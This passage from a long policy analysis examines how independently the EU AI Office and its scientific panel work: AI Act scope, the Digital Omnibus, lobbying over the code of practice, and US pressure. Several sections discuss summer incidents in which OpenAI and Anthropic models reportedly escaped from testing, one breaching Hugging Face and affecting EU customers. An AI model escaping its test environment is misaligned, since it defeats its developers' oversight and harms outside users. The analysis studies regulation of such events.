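The first question to OpenAI and Anthropic is the most searching because it covers all breaches, not just those the companies had disclosed. It closely matches the experts' worry about unreported incidents. The European Commission doesn't say which questions came from the panel, but this would be a natural one. If the answers reveal further breaches, the panel will have added to what the Office knows without sending an alert.

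The panel may have had less than a week to contribute its questions. The European Commission says the panel did so after the special meeting on 9 October, and Euronews reported five days later that the Office had sent its requests. The panel would have had longer only if the Office followed up with more questions later in the month. Less than a week would hardly have been long enough for the panel's formal procedure for requesting a provider's documents, so the Office more likely invited suggestions and chose which ones to use.

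The companies' replies are not public, and the Commission hasn't said whether any panel members have read them.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers the summer's incidents, the Commission may have no power to punish them. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement because of this exemption.

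Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny, he also said that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because it escaped. This objection is strong, because putting something into service normally means deciding to do so, and neither company decided to let its model out.

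A Commission official, speaking anonymously in the same report, replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a good argument that somebody should be responsible, but it doesn't show that the Act makes anybody responsible.

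The text of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission about such a model can also begin before the provider has finished training it. These duties would be strange if the Act exempted everything a provider does before release. A provider could answer that Article 55 covers only the continued development of models already on sale, which would leave the exemption intact for new ones.

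Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a related theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on how carefully the company had assessed the risk beforehand, and would not have to argue that an escaped agent is a product.

Some of the dispute depends on facts that are not public. One is whether a version of each model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen. Another is whether the EU was affected, a question put to both companies. The anonymous official's theory fails if it was not.

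Panel members can help the Office judge how a model escaped and how much damage it did, but the meaning of "placing on the market" is a question for the EU's courts. Virkkunen took a side in this dispute, perhaps unintentionally, when she said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

The Commission is claiming a broad power over two American companies, though lawyers doubt that it has this power. The claim is some evidence of independence, because a supervisor that mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel with industry or Washington could have used the exemption as an excuse not to make it. The evidence is weak for now, because the claim carries little risk for the Commission until it opens a case.

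### Where things stood in early December

The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The European Commission says that members spent the afternoon discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still deciding what their first work would cover. That is slow for a field in which new models appear every few weeks, but less surprising for 60 people with other jobs who had met only twice before.

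The Office was also still preparing for its most demanding task. Four days after the meeting, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify as an evaluator, how long the access should last, and on what grounds a company might delay or redact the findings.

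Evaluators with that kind of access could examine models before release, when the summer's incidents happened. A test of a finished product might come too late to prevent another incident. But the Office's questions are fairly basic, which suggests it doesn't yet have a settled method for this kind of evaluation.

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert, a formal model evaluation by the Office, an opinion from the panel or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. The lack of a fine means very little four months into enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against the platform X, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine.

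The lack of a published alert is harder to interpret, because the Secretariat might not publish one. The summer's incidents were an obvious occasion for an alert, but the Office was already in contact with both companies, so a vote might have added little. The lack of a published opinion is more disappointing, because writing one requires no enforcement powers and the panel's members had plenty to say on 9 October.

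According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

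## What did the simplification law change for the two bodies?

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed or lightened many duties for companies, but it also gave the AI Office stronger powers and more to supervise. It changed almost nothing for the scientific panel.

### Where the law came from

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He partly blamed the weight of EU regulation, and a year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. In January 2025 the Commission launched a competitiveness programme that aimed to cut companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter. It then began to propose "omnibus" laws, which simplify existing laws in batches. National leaders had also asked for this. There have been ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from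 farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws.

The AI part followed on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) does not name its drafters, but its financial statement lists DG CNECT as the department concerned and describes which of its staff the AI Office hoped to reassign. Officials in the Office therefore probably helped to draft the changes to their own powers. This is normal, since the department that runs a law usually drafts the amendments to it, but it means a department whose job includes promoting AI had a large influence on which parts of the Act to lighten.

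The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of alternatives that usually accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and left no real options to compare, but delaying the rules on hiring software by more than a year doesn't look purely technical. The Commission relied mainly on its own analysis and on consultations, the last of which drew 513 responses and closed five weeks before the proposal came out. Skipping a study for fear of unwelcome findings can be a form of politicisation, but haste is at least as likely an explanation here. The original dates would have applied if lawmakers had not finished by 2 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

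The panel could not have filled the gap, because it had no members until June 2026, after Parliament and the Council had agreed on the text in early May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The table compares the proposal with the text that the European Union adopted on 8 July.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
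| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready; December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest | Fixed at December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI systems that only the Office supervises | Those from a model's own provider, except in regulated products, and those in the largest platforms and search engines | Adds systems from other companies in the provider's group; adds exceptions for critical infrastructure, justice, police, border control and finance |
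| The Office's powers over these systems | Left mostly for the Commission to define later | Set out in Articles 75a to 75d |
| Checks on some of these systems before sale | The Commission may hand them to outside certification bodies | The Commission must hand them over |
| The Office's resources | No clause | "Adequate resources" for enforcement |
| National authorities' access to panel experts | Direct, without the Commission | No change |

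### Relief for companies

Most of the relief concerns high-risk AI. Duties for uses such as hiring and exam scoring now start 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start a year later. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay exempts more systems. The law also moves machinery to separate safety rules and gives simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small businesses.

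The Commission's main argument for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Two data protection bodies accepted that this was partly true in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. But they worried about the effect on fundamental rights and doubted that a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty.

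Lawmakers set fixed dates and rejected some of the Commission's other cuts. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register AI systems that they use in a high-risk area but judge not to be high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, while encouraging companies to claim the exemption without much thought. The final law still requires registration, but in a shorter form. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

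The makers of the most capable models benefit from the delay only if they also sell high-risk systems. Their duties for the models themselves have not changed.

### A larger remit for the AI Office

Under the 2024 text, the Office could already supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Article 75 now makes this power explicitly exclusive to the Office and extends it to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group. The power also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

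If Google sold a Gemini-based tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise Google, while the French authorities would supervise a French employer that used the tool. National authorities would still supervise a start-up unconnected to Google that built a similar tool on Gemini.

Parliament and the Council both added exceptions to the Commission's plan, Inside Privacy reports. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* lists law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions among the Council's exceptions. The Council's text restrained the Commission's ambitions, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. The final law also exempts critical infrastructure such as power grids. In most of these areas, governments guard their own powers or already have specialised regulators,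 so the exceptions may reflect a wish to keep national control more than doubts about the Office's independence.

Articles 75a to 75c let the Office pursue a case from start to finish for the systems within its remit. Its officials can demand documents, order a company to give them access to the system, and enter the company's premises in the EU to copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can make a company's commitments binding and close the case. Otherwise it can find an infringement and impose a fine, with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to comply. It must publish these decisions.

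The European Commission had proposed to define most of these powers itself in a later implementing act. Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law instead, so a future commissioner who wanted a weaker AI Office could not narrow them without the legislators' approval. The gain in political independence is modest, because a commissioner could still discourage the Office from using its powers.

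The inspection powers apply only to AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Office still relies on Articles 91 to 93, which let it demand documents and evaluate a model but not search a company's offices. An inspection about a chatbot might produce evidence about the underlying model, and the Office could probably use it, because Article 75a lets it use what it collects for the purposes of the Act. But the most useful records about an American model are probably in the United States, where the Office cannot conduct inspections.

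The Office also has little to enforce with its new powers for now. Until December 2027, it can use them mainly against banned practices and against companies that fail to disclose or label AI-generated content.

Some of the new tasks bring the Office closer to the companies it supervises. It is now responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, mainly those that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical traits. An office that had approved a system would have a motive to overlook its faults later. Outside certification bodies must carry out the checks, which reduces that problem, although they act on the Commission's behalf.

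The Office may also run an EU-level "sandbox", in which companies develop and test new systems under its supervision before release. Sandboxes are partly meant to speed up access to the market, so the Office could later investigate a product it had helped to launch. National authorities face the same problem, because the Act requires every member state to have a sandbox too.

### Money and staff

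The new Article 64(3) entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcing the Act. Recital 29, in the law's preamble, adds that these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage gives a figure, and Article 64(3) applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Council and Parliament can still decide the amount when they negotiate the EU's budget. Parliament could in theory take the Commission to court for underfunding the Office, but judges would probably be reluctant to decide what level of resources is adequate.

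The clause is more useful in a political argument. It covers only enforcement, so DG CNECT cannot satisfy it by spending more on AI factories. Members of Parliament who think the Office is too small can now also say that the Commission is neglecting a legal duty.

In the proposal's financial statement, the Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time posts for the new work, 15 of which it could fill by reassigning existing staff. The other 38 would be new, and all would go to external staff, mostly on contracts. The only permanent officials in the plan were five people the Commission already employed, so the Commission had not planned to provide what Recital 29 calls for.

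The figure of 38 matches the number of extra staff McNeil reported in July 2026, so the current recruitment is probably for these posts. In that case, the Commission budgeted for them to cover the Office's additional work on AI systems, not to strengthen its supervision of general-purpose models. Model supervision could even lose staff, because the Commission planned to reassign 15 existing staff despite writing that the existing staff were fully occupied. The effect depends largely on how managers divide the work, and some specialists will be able to test a model and the product built on it together.

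Most of the money was to come from the Digital Europe Programme, including about €6.3 million in 2027 that the Commission would take from the programme's budget for AI projects. DG CNECT would have to give up some promotion of AI to pay for more supervision. The Commission justified using the programme by saying that the amendments served the programme's goal of "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe". That is an odd reason for hiring people who may have to take a product off the market, but the phrase may mean little, because officials have to fit every expense to a programme's goals.

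Article 75a gives the Office one new source of funds. When a company has broken the rules on AI systems, the Office can recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement in that case. It cannot recover the cost of routine monitoring or of investigations that find no breach. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office does not gain financially from imposing them.

### What changed for the panel

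The simplification law's only direct change for the panel is to the fees national authorities pay its experts. These authorities can ask the experts for help and may have to pay for it, and Article 69(2) now sets the fee at the rate the Commission pays. An expert therefore earns the same from a national authority as from the Commission, and has no financial reason to prefer the Commission's work. The change does not extend pay to work that members start themselves.

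The Commission also proposed a more important change, which was not adopted. To simplify the procedure, it suggested letting member states consult the experts directly. These requests currently go through the Secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run. Direct access would have given the panel's members clients outside the Commission and made it harder for the Office to influence which questions they worked on, so it is a little surprising that the Commission proposed it.

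The offer of direct access might not have achieved much. The Commission proposed to delete Article 69(3), which requires it to organise member states' access to the experts, but under the 2025 implementing regulation their requests would still have gone to the Secretariat unless the Commission had changed that regulation too. Parliament and the Council kept Article 69(3) and dropped the sentence about direct access from the preamble.

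### What the law left alone

The adopted text leaves the rest of the panel's mandate intact. It amends Articles 64 and 69 but not Article 68, which contains the panel's tasks and the experts' duty to be independent. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the test for systemic risk and the duties of the providers concerned, are also unchanged. So is everything between Articles 77 and 95, including qualified alerts under Article 90 and the Commission's powers to investigate models and order measures. Article 101, on fines for model providers, did not change either. The Commission had not proposed to amend any of these provisions.

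For general-purpose models, the exception is Article 56, on codes of practice. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code covered the providers' duties. The Commission now makes that assessment alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It can also no longer give a code general validity across the EU, which it could do only through a procedure in which member states voted. Member states therefore have slightly less influence over whether a code the Office helped draw up is good enough.

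### Stronger supervisor, or too much power in one place?

On one reading, the simplification law strengthened the AI Office even though it was meant to reduce regulation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text Parliament approved, has a separate heading for the Office's stronger role. In its proposal, the Commission argued that a single supervisor would prevent conflicting national decisions and build expertise that member states struggle to find. Member states' delays in setting up their own enforcement support this argument. The power to inspect and fine companies also makes the Office less dependent on what they choose to tell it.

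On the other reading, the law concentrated power in a body with no separate standing. It gave the Office exclusive control over AI in the largest platforms, taking those systems away from national authorities, which the Act requires to be independent. The Office has no such duty. Recital 33 says that the Office should have the "responsibilities" of a market surveillance authority as well as its powers, so a lawyer could argue that independence is one of them. But that is only a recital, and Article 75a mentions only powers. Lawmakers also amended Article 64, the obvious place for a clause on the Office's independence, but added only the sentence about resources.

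The EDPB and EDPS agreed that central supervision had advantages, but they worried that making it exclusive might leave national authorities unable to act if the Office "has not already acted or does not want to". One supervisor's reluctance does limited harm if other authorities can take up the case, but nobody can step in for an exclusive supervisor. The objection applies whether the reluctance comes from politics, overwork or an honest disagreement about the evidence.

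The Council took up some of the data protection bodies' concerns, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and the final law partly addresses this concern. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to look into it. Within four months, the Office must say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. If the Office refuses, the national authority still cannot act against the provider, but it can challenge the Office's explanation in public or raise it at the AI Board.

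The panel still has no equivalent right when the Office closes an alert. Parliament and the Council could have added one to Article 90 while amending the Act. They may not have considered it, because the Commission had not proposed any change to that article and the deadline was tight.

The data protection bodies also asked lawmakers to state in Article 75 itself that the Office does not supervise AI used by EU institutions, partly to keep supervision independent, since the Office would otherwise be judging its own employer. The final law includes this statement only in the preamble. The practical risk is small because Article 74 already assigns that supervision to the EDPS, which is separate from the Commission. But the Office still has a conflict of interest when it judges a company whose products the Commission is promoting.

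Both readings have merit, because they concern different kinds of independence. The Office is better able to stand up to companies than it was before July 2026. Its position within the Commission has not changed, but the Commission now has the final say over more products, so political interference could do more damage. The complaint about concentrated power is much weaker for general-purpose models, because the Commission was already their only supervisor.

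## Has political or commercial pressure changed their findings?

Nobody has shown publicly that the AI Office or the scientific panel changed a finding because of political or commercial pressure. There is much better evidence that companies and governments influenced the rules the Office enforces and when some of those rules start to apply.

Lobbying over rules is ordinary politics. A company can fairly argue that a testing requirement costs too much, but it shouldn't ask officials to record a failed test as a pass. Rules can still affect findings indirectly, because if companies don't have to test for a certain risk, there may never be any results about it.

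### What would show it

Proving politicisation requires evidence of both the change and the reason for it. For an altered finding, the evidence could be two versions of an evaluation, the second milder, and a message from the trade department sent between them. For a delay, it could be reports on American models repeatedly coming out just after rounds of tariff talks. For a test that never took place, it could be a specialist's proposal and a manager's note rejecting it for a policy reason.

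Outsiders rarely see such papers, because officials have good reasons to keep even honest drafts confidential and would risk disciplinary action if they leaked one. Someone can also apply pressure in a private conversation, which leaves no document.

There is also very little published work to examine. Most publications from the Office and its department interpret rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, covers who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. It contains a legal analysis and a checklist for companies, but it doesn't assess any model. Because there are no published findings about a particular model and no written opinions from the panel, the absence of altered findings is weak evidence that pressure has had no effect. Readers have to look instead at how the Commission behaved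 under pressure in related cases.

### The code of practice

Model providers can sign the voluntary code of practice and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office selected thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Two of the drafters, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the scientific panel.

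The code is the closest public example of expert judgement under pressure in a process the Office ran. It is a set of rules, so a change to it isn't in itself a changed finding, but the drafters had to decide which dangers count as systemic risks, which is partly a question of fact.

The table tracks some of the points that matter most for findings. The providers' requests come from *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper now in the German parliament's lobby register. The other columns draw on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code on systemic risk.

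| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | What providers asked for | Final code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of five risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Take it off the list | Not one of the four listed risks, but an example to consider when looking for others |
| Outside assessment before release | Needed if the provider can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Optional, and encouraged only if both conditions apply | Needed unless the model is no riskier than an accepted reference model, or the provider searches and finds no qualified evaluator |
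| Evaluators' access | Includes the model's inner workings | Ordinary queries only | "Adequate" access, which can include the inner workings |
| Evaluators' freedom to report results | Guaranteed | No public disclosure | Not mentioned in the appendix on outside evaluation |
| Key performance indicators | Dozens | Remove several | None |

The companies called deep access for evaluators a "red line", yet the final code requires outside evaluation by default, which suggests that they did not dictate the text. The code allows two exemptions. To qualify for the first, a new model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the most advanced models will rarely meet that condition. The second is easier to use because few evaluators are qualified. A company can rely on its own tests if, for example, it keeps a public call open for 20 working days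 and finds nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the drafters had weakened the safeguards considerably between the first draft and the third, but had made outside assessment harder to avoid than it was in the second.

The companies did better on discrimination, which the drafters removed from the mandatory list in the third draft, in March 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, presents this as a lobbying victory. The investigators obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for the change in identical words. Some phrases they quote from these papers also appear in the joint position paper, so the coordination probably involved more than two companies.

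Honest uncertainty about the definition of systemic risk, followed by a compromise, explains this change at least as well as political pressure does. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and the companies argued that discrimination isn't. Their argument has merit, since even a crude formula for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people. The drafters also made a reasonable point in the second draft when they wrote that many products can inherit one model's bias. But according to the position paper, the chairs had suggested removing discrimination from the list in their feedback form, so they had doubts before the companies answered, although lobbying over the first draft may have prompted those doubts.

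The Commission did send a political signal, though. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", as Corporate Europe Observatory reports. The industry paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* complained that the second draft contradicted the Commission's goals of simplifying rules and encouraging innovation, and that performance indicators would distract from real safety. A month after Virkkunen's promise, the third draft dropped the indicators, and its authors wrote that they had focused on streamlining and simplifying.

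This is the clearest link between the competitiveness drive and the content of the code. The evidence for it is timing and shared vocabulary, and drafters often simplify a long document in the third draft anyway. But they must have known what the commissioner wanted.

### Who had access to the drafters

Other complaints concerned the process. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies among those invited, nearly half the total. Around 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance to an online platform, where participants voted on them. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one of them, officials said only minor changes were still possible. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that took part, says it complained in a submission that the third draft moved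 further from the spirit of the Act.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). He said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the third draft of the code, which lists provider workshops among the key features of the process. A better defence would have been that providers know most about how their models work and would have to follow the code.

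A second complaint came near the end of the drafting, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had just retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, the think tank that Moës used to lead. They argued that some people in the EU now judged the code's success by whether big companies signed it, and that companies could therefore weaken it by threatening not to sign.

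That account of how commercial pressure worked seems plausible. A voluntary code that no major provider signs is of little use, so the drafters had to keep asking what companies would accept. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. But neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Nemitz and Oueslati describe an order from the Commission to the drafters.

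The Commission also hired three consultancies, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to large technology companies. Microsoft, for instance, gave Wavestone a partner award in late 2024, while the firm was working for the Office. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments can influence which ones the drafters notice. However, Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify a biased summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied EU conflict-of-interest rules, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict.

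In its reply to the French Senate's opinion on the code, the European Commission described the code as the work of independent experts and a compromise among more than a thousand participants. The drafters of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but thought the result was the best framework of its kind in the world. In the same statement, they criticised the Commission for understaffing the AI Office and urged it to change how it recruits. They published these complaints alongside the Commission's own document, so they don't seem afraid of the Commission, and their praise for the chapter carries some weight.

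The Commission also missed the 2 May 2025 deadline for the code, publishing it on 10 July. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* links the delay to criticism from many sides and intense lobbying by digital giants. The drafters had already written in March that they needed more time for consultation. The volume of comments probably explains most of the delay, since a late code both helped and hurt companies. It gave them an argument for postponing their duties, but left them about three weeks to prepare before those duties began.

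### The calls to pause the Act

In June 2025 Virkkunen wanted to keep the option of delaying parts of the Act if standards and guidelines came late (IAPP, *A view from Brussels*). At a ministerial meeting that month, member states supported the idea of a delay (Andrews, *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister at the time, called the rules "confusing" and asked for a pause (Reuters, *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?*). On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on some duties, including those for general-purpose models (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

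Regnier answered the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," he said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He was more accommodating in the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said that the Act's legal deadlines left the Commission little room, but that it took industry's concerns extremely seriously, could discuss when the code would start to apply, and would propose a simplification law later that year.

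Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, as planned. In September a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed a narrower delay, covering the high-risk rules.

The pressure on timing partly worked. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and its decisions fit that explanation well. It proposed a delay where standards were missing but kept the date for general-purpose models, where the code could fill the gap, even though the chief executives had asked for a pause there too. Keeping that date placed little burden on companies, however, because the Commission couldn't fine model providers for another year. Lack of readiness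 explains which rules the Commission delayed, but the competitiveness drive probably helps explain why it chose a delay over other remedies, such as interim guidance.

The July briefing also gave a small example of loyalty coming before accuracy. A reporter pointed out that Virkkunen had said the standards would be ready the following month, when nobody expected them before the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that they would be ready when they were ready, but he wouldn't correct Virkkunen. Nothing important depended on his answer, and loyalty is part of a spokesperson's job. It isn't part of the job for the specialists who assess models, but they work under the same commissioner.

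### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the EU's AI code of practice. Bertuzzi and Whitford reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (2025) that the letter opposed adopting the code in its current form. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter (The Star, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, 2025). One leading AI scientist told MLex that the drafters should treat the letter as suggestions for improving the code (*US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*).

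The letter cannot have caused the change on discrimination, because the drafters had made it a month earlier. The letter may have influenced smaller edits to the final text, but the Commission still published the code and kept the outside evaluations that companies had resisted.

The Digital Services Act is a better test of whether pressure changes the findings of a regulator inside a political executive. DG CNECT enforces it under the same commissioner as the AI Act, and its cases have gone further. In July 2024, six months before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commission told X that it appeared to be breaking the law in three ways, including by misleading users with blue checkmarks that anyone could buy. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for the same three breaches. The Commission therefore kept its findings after the change of government in Washington, even though the new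 administration objected strongly to the EU's digital laws.

American objections continued after the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's legal challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Regnier said the Commission had a solid case and was ready to defend it in court.

Slow procedure probably explains most of the 17 months the Commission took to get from its preliminary findings to a fine. This was the first penalty under a new law, the company was likely to go to court, and the preliminary findings had already taken seven months. Politics may have added a few months, since Trump was in office for most of the 17 months and the Commission could have feared tariffs.

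Pressure on the EU's digital laws increased in 2026. US lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). In October, the US repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission relayed this to national governments and declined to comment.

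The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so relaying the message that steel tariffs depend on softer enforcement was part of its job. But the commissioners who hear that message will also decide the first large fine against an AI company. The reported threats concern platform and competition laws, not the AI Act, though that could change if the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

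The Commission faces political pressure from members of the European Parliament as well as from Washington. In September 2026 MEPs demanded that it force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms (AFP's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026)). In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. That finding is weak evidence of resistance to American pressure, because TikTok's parent company is Chinese.

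The X case suggests that a department under political control can reach an unwelcome finding and stick to it. The comparison is somewhat generous to the AI Office, though, because anyone could see how X sold its checkmarks, so softening that finding would have looked absurd. Outsiders usually can't repeat a test of how well an unreleased model attacks computer networks, so a manager could soften the test's conclusions with much less risk of discovery.

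### Work that nobody commissioned

When the drafters of the code's safety chapter finished in July 2025, they warned that the AI Office seemed unable to follow trends at the frontier of AI development. Its staff were exceptional but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines, so the drafters wrote that it was "nobody's job" to study what was happening at the frontier and what it meant for the Office.

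This is the best public evidence of findings that the Office never commissioned. It comes from people who had worked with the Office for nine months and were willing to criticise it. They blamed workload and incentives rather than orders to ignore problems. A staff shortage fits this evidence much better than politicisation does, although the size of the staff is itself partly a political choice.

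The gap has since narrowed. The Commission awarded its contracts on loss of control a few months later. Uuk reports that at the Advisory Forum's meeting in November 2026, the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This choice of subjects suggests that the Office was not trying to avoid bad news.

### Could the pressure now be to overstate the danger?

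By autumn 2026 the political mood had changed. In late August Virkkunen told a Finnish broadcaster that the EU considered loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks (Anadolu Agency's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026)). Uuk reports that the EU backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance. In November European leaders met Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer known for his warnings about the technology, to discuss both industry and risk (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026)).

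The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more than they had volunteered. These steps are fair evidence that fear of Washington had not stopped the Office from acting. They are weaker evidence of independence, because by then the Commission's leaders wanted to look firm.

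The Commission now has some reasons to prefer alarming conclusions. Its spokesman publicly scolded providers in September, before the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic its formal questions about the incidents. A finding by the staff that the incidents were minor would embarrass him. An alarming finding would also help the understaffed Office ask for more money.

A third reason is that an official who wants to bring a case over an escaped model has a motive to overstate its effects in Europe, because the Commission's theory about such models depends on an effect on the EU market.

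The Office's choice of contractors could tilt its findings the same way. The Irish Times reports that Beth Barnes, the head of METR, has spoken of something like a 1% chance of AI taking over. The same article cites the International AI Safety Report, in which experts disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Someone who studies loss of control for a living is likely to lean towards finding them plausible. But the Office still has to judge for itself what the contractors' tools show.

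There is no evidence so far that the Office has exaggerated anything. The companies themselves disclosed the summer's incidents, so the Commission did not invent the problem. Exaggeration is also riskier than understatement. A company that faces a fine can challenge an inflated finding in court, and the US government already accuses the Commission of overreach in the X case. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*, a senior Justice Department official said the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. An overly mild finding pleases the company, and other people may never learn that a stronger draft existed. So even when the Commission's leaders want to sound tough, politics is more likely to distort the Office's work by quietly softening findings than by inflating them.

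### The panel

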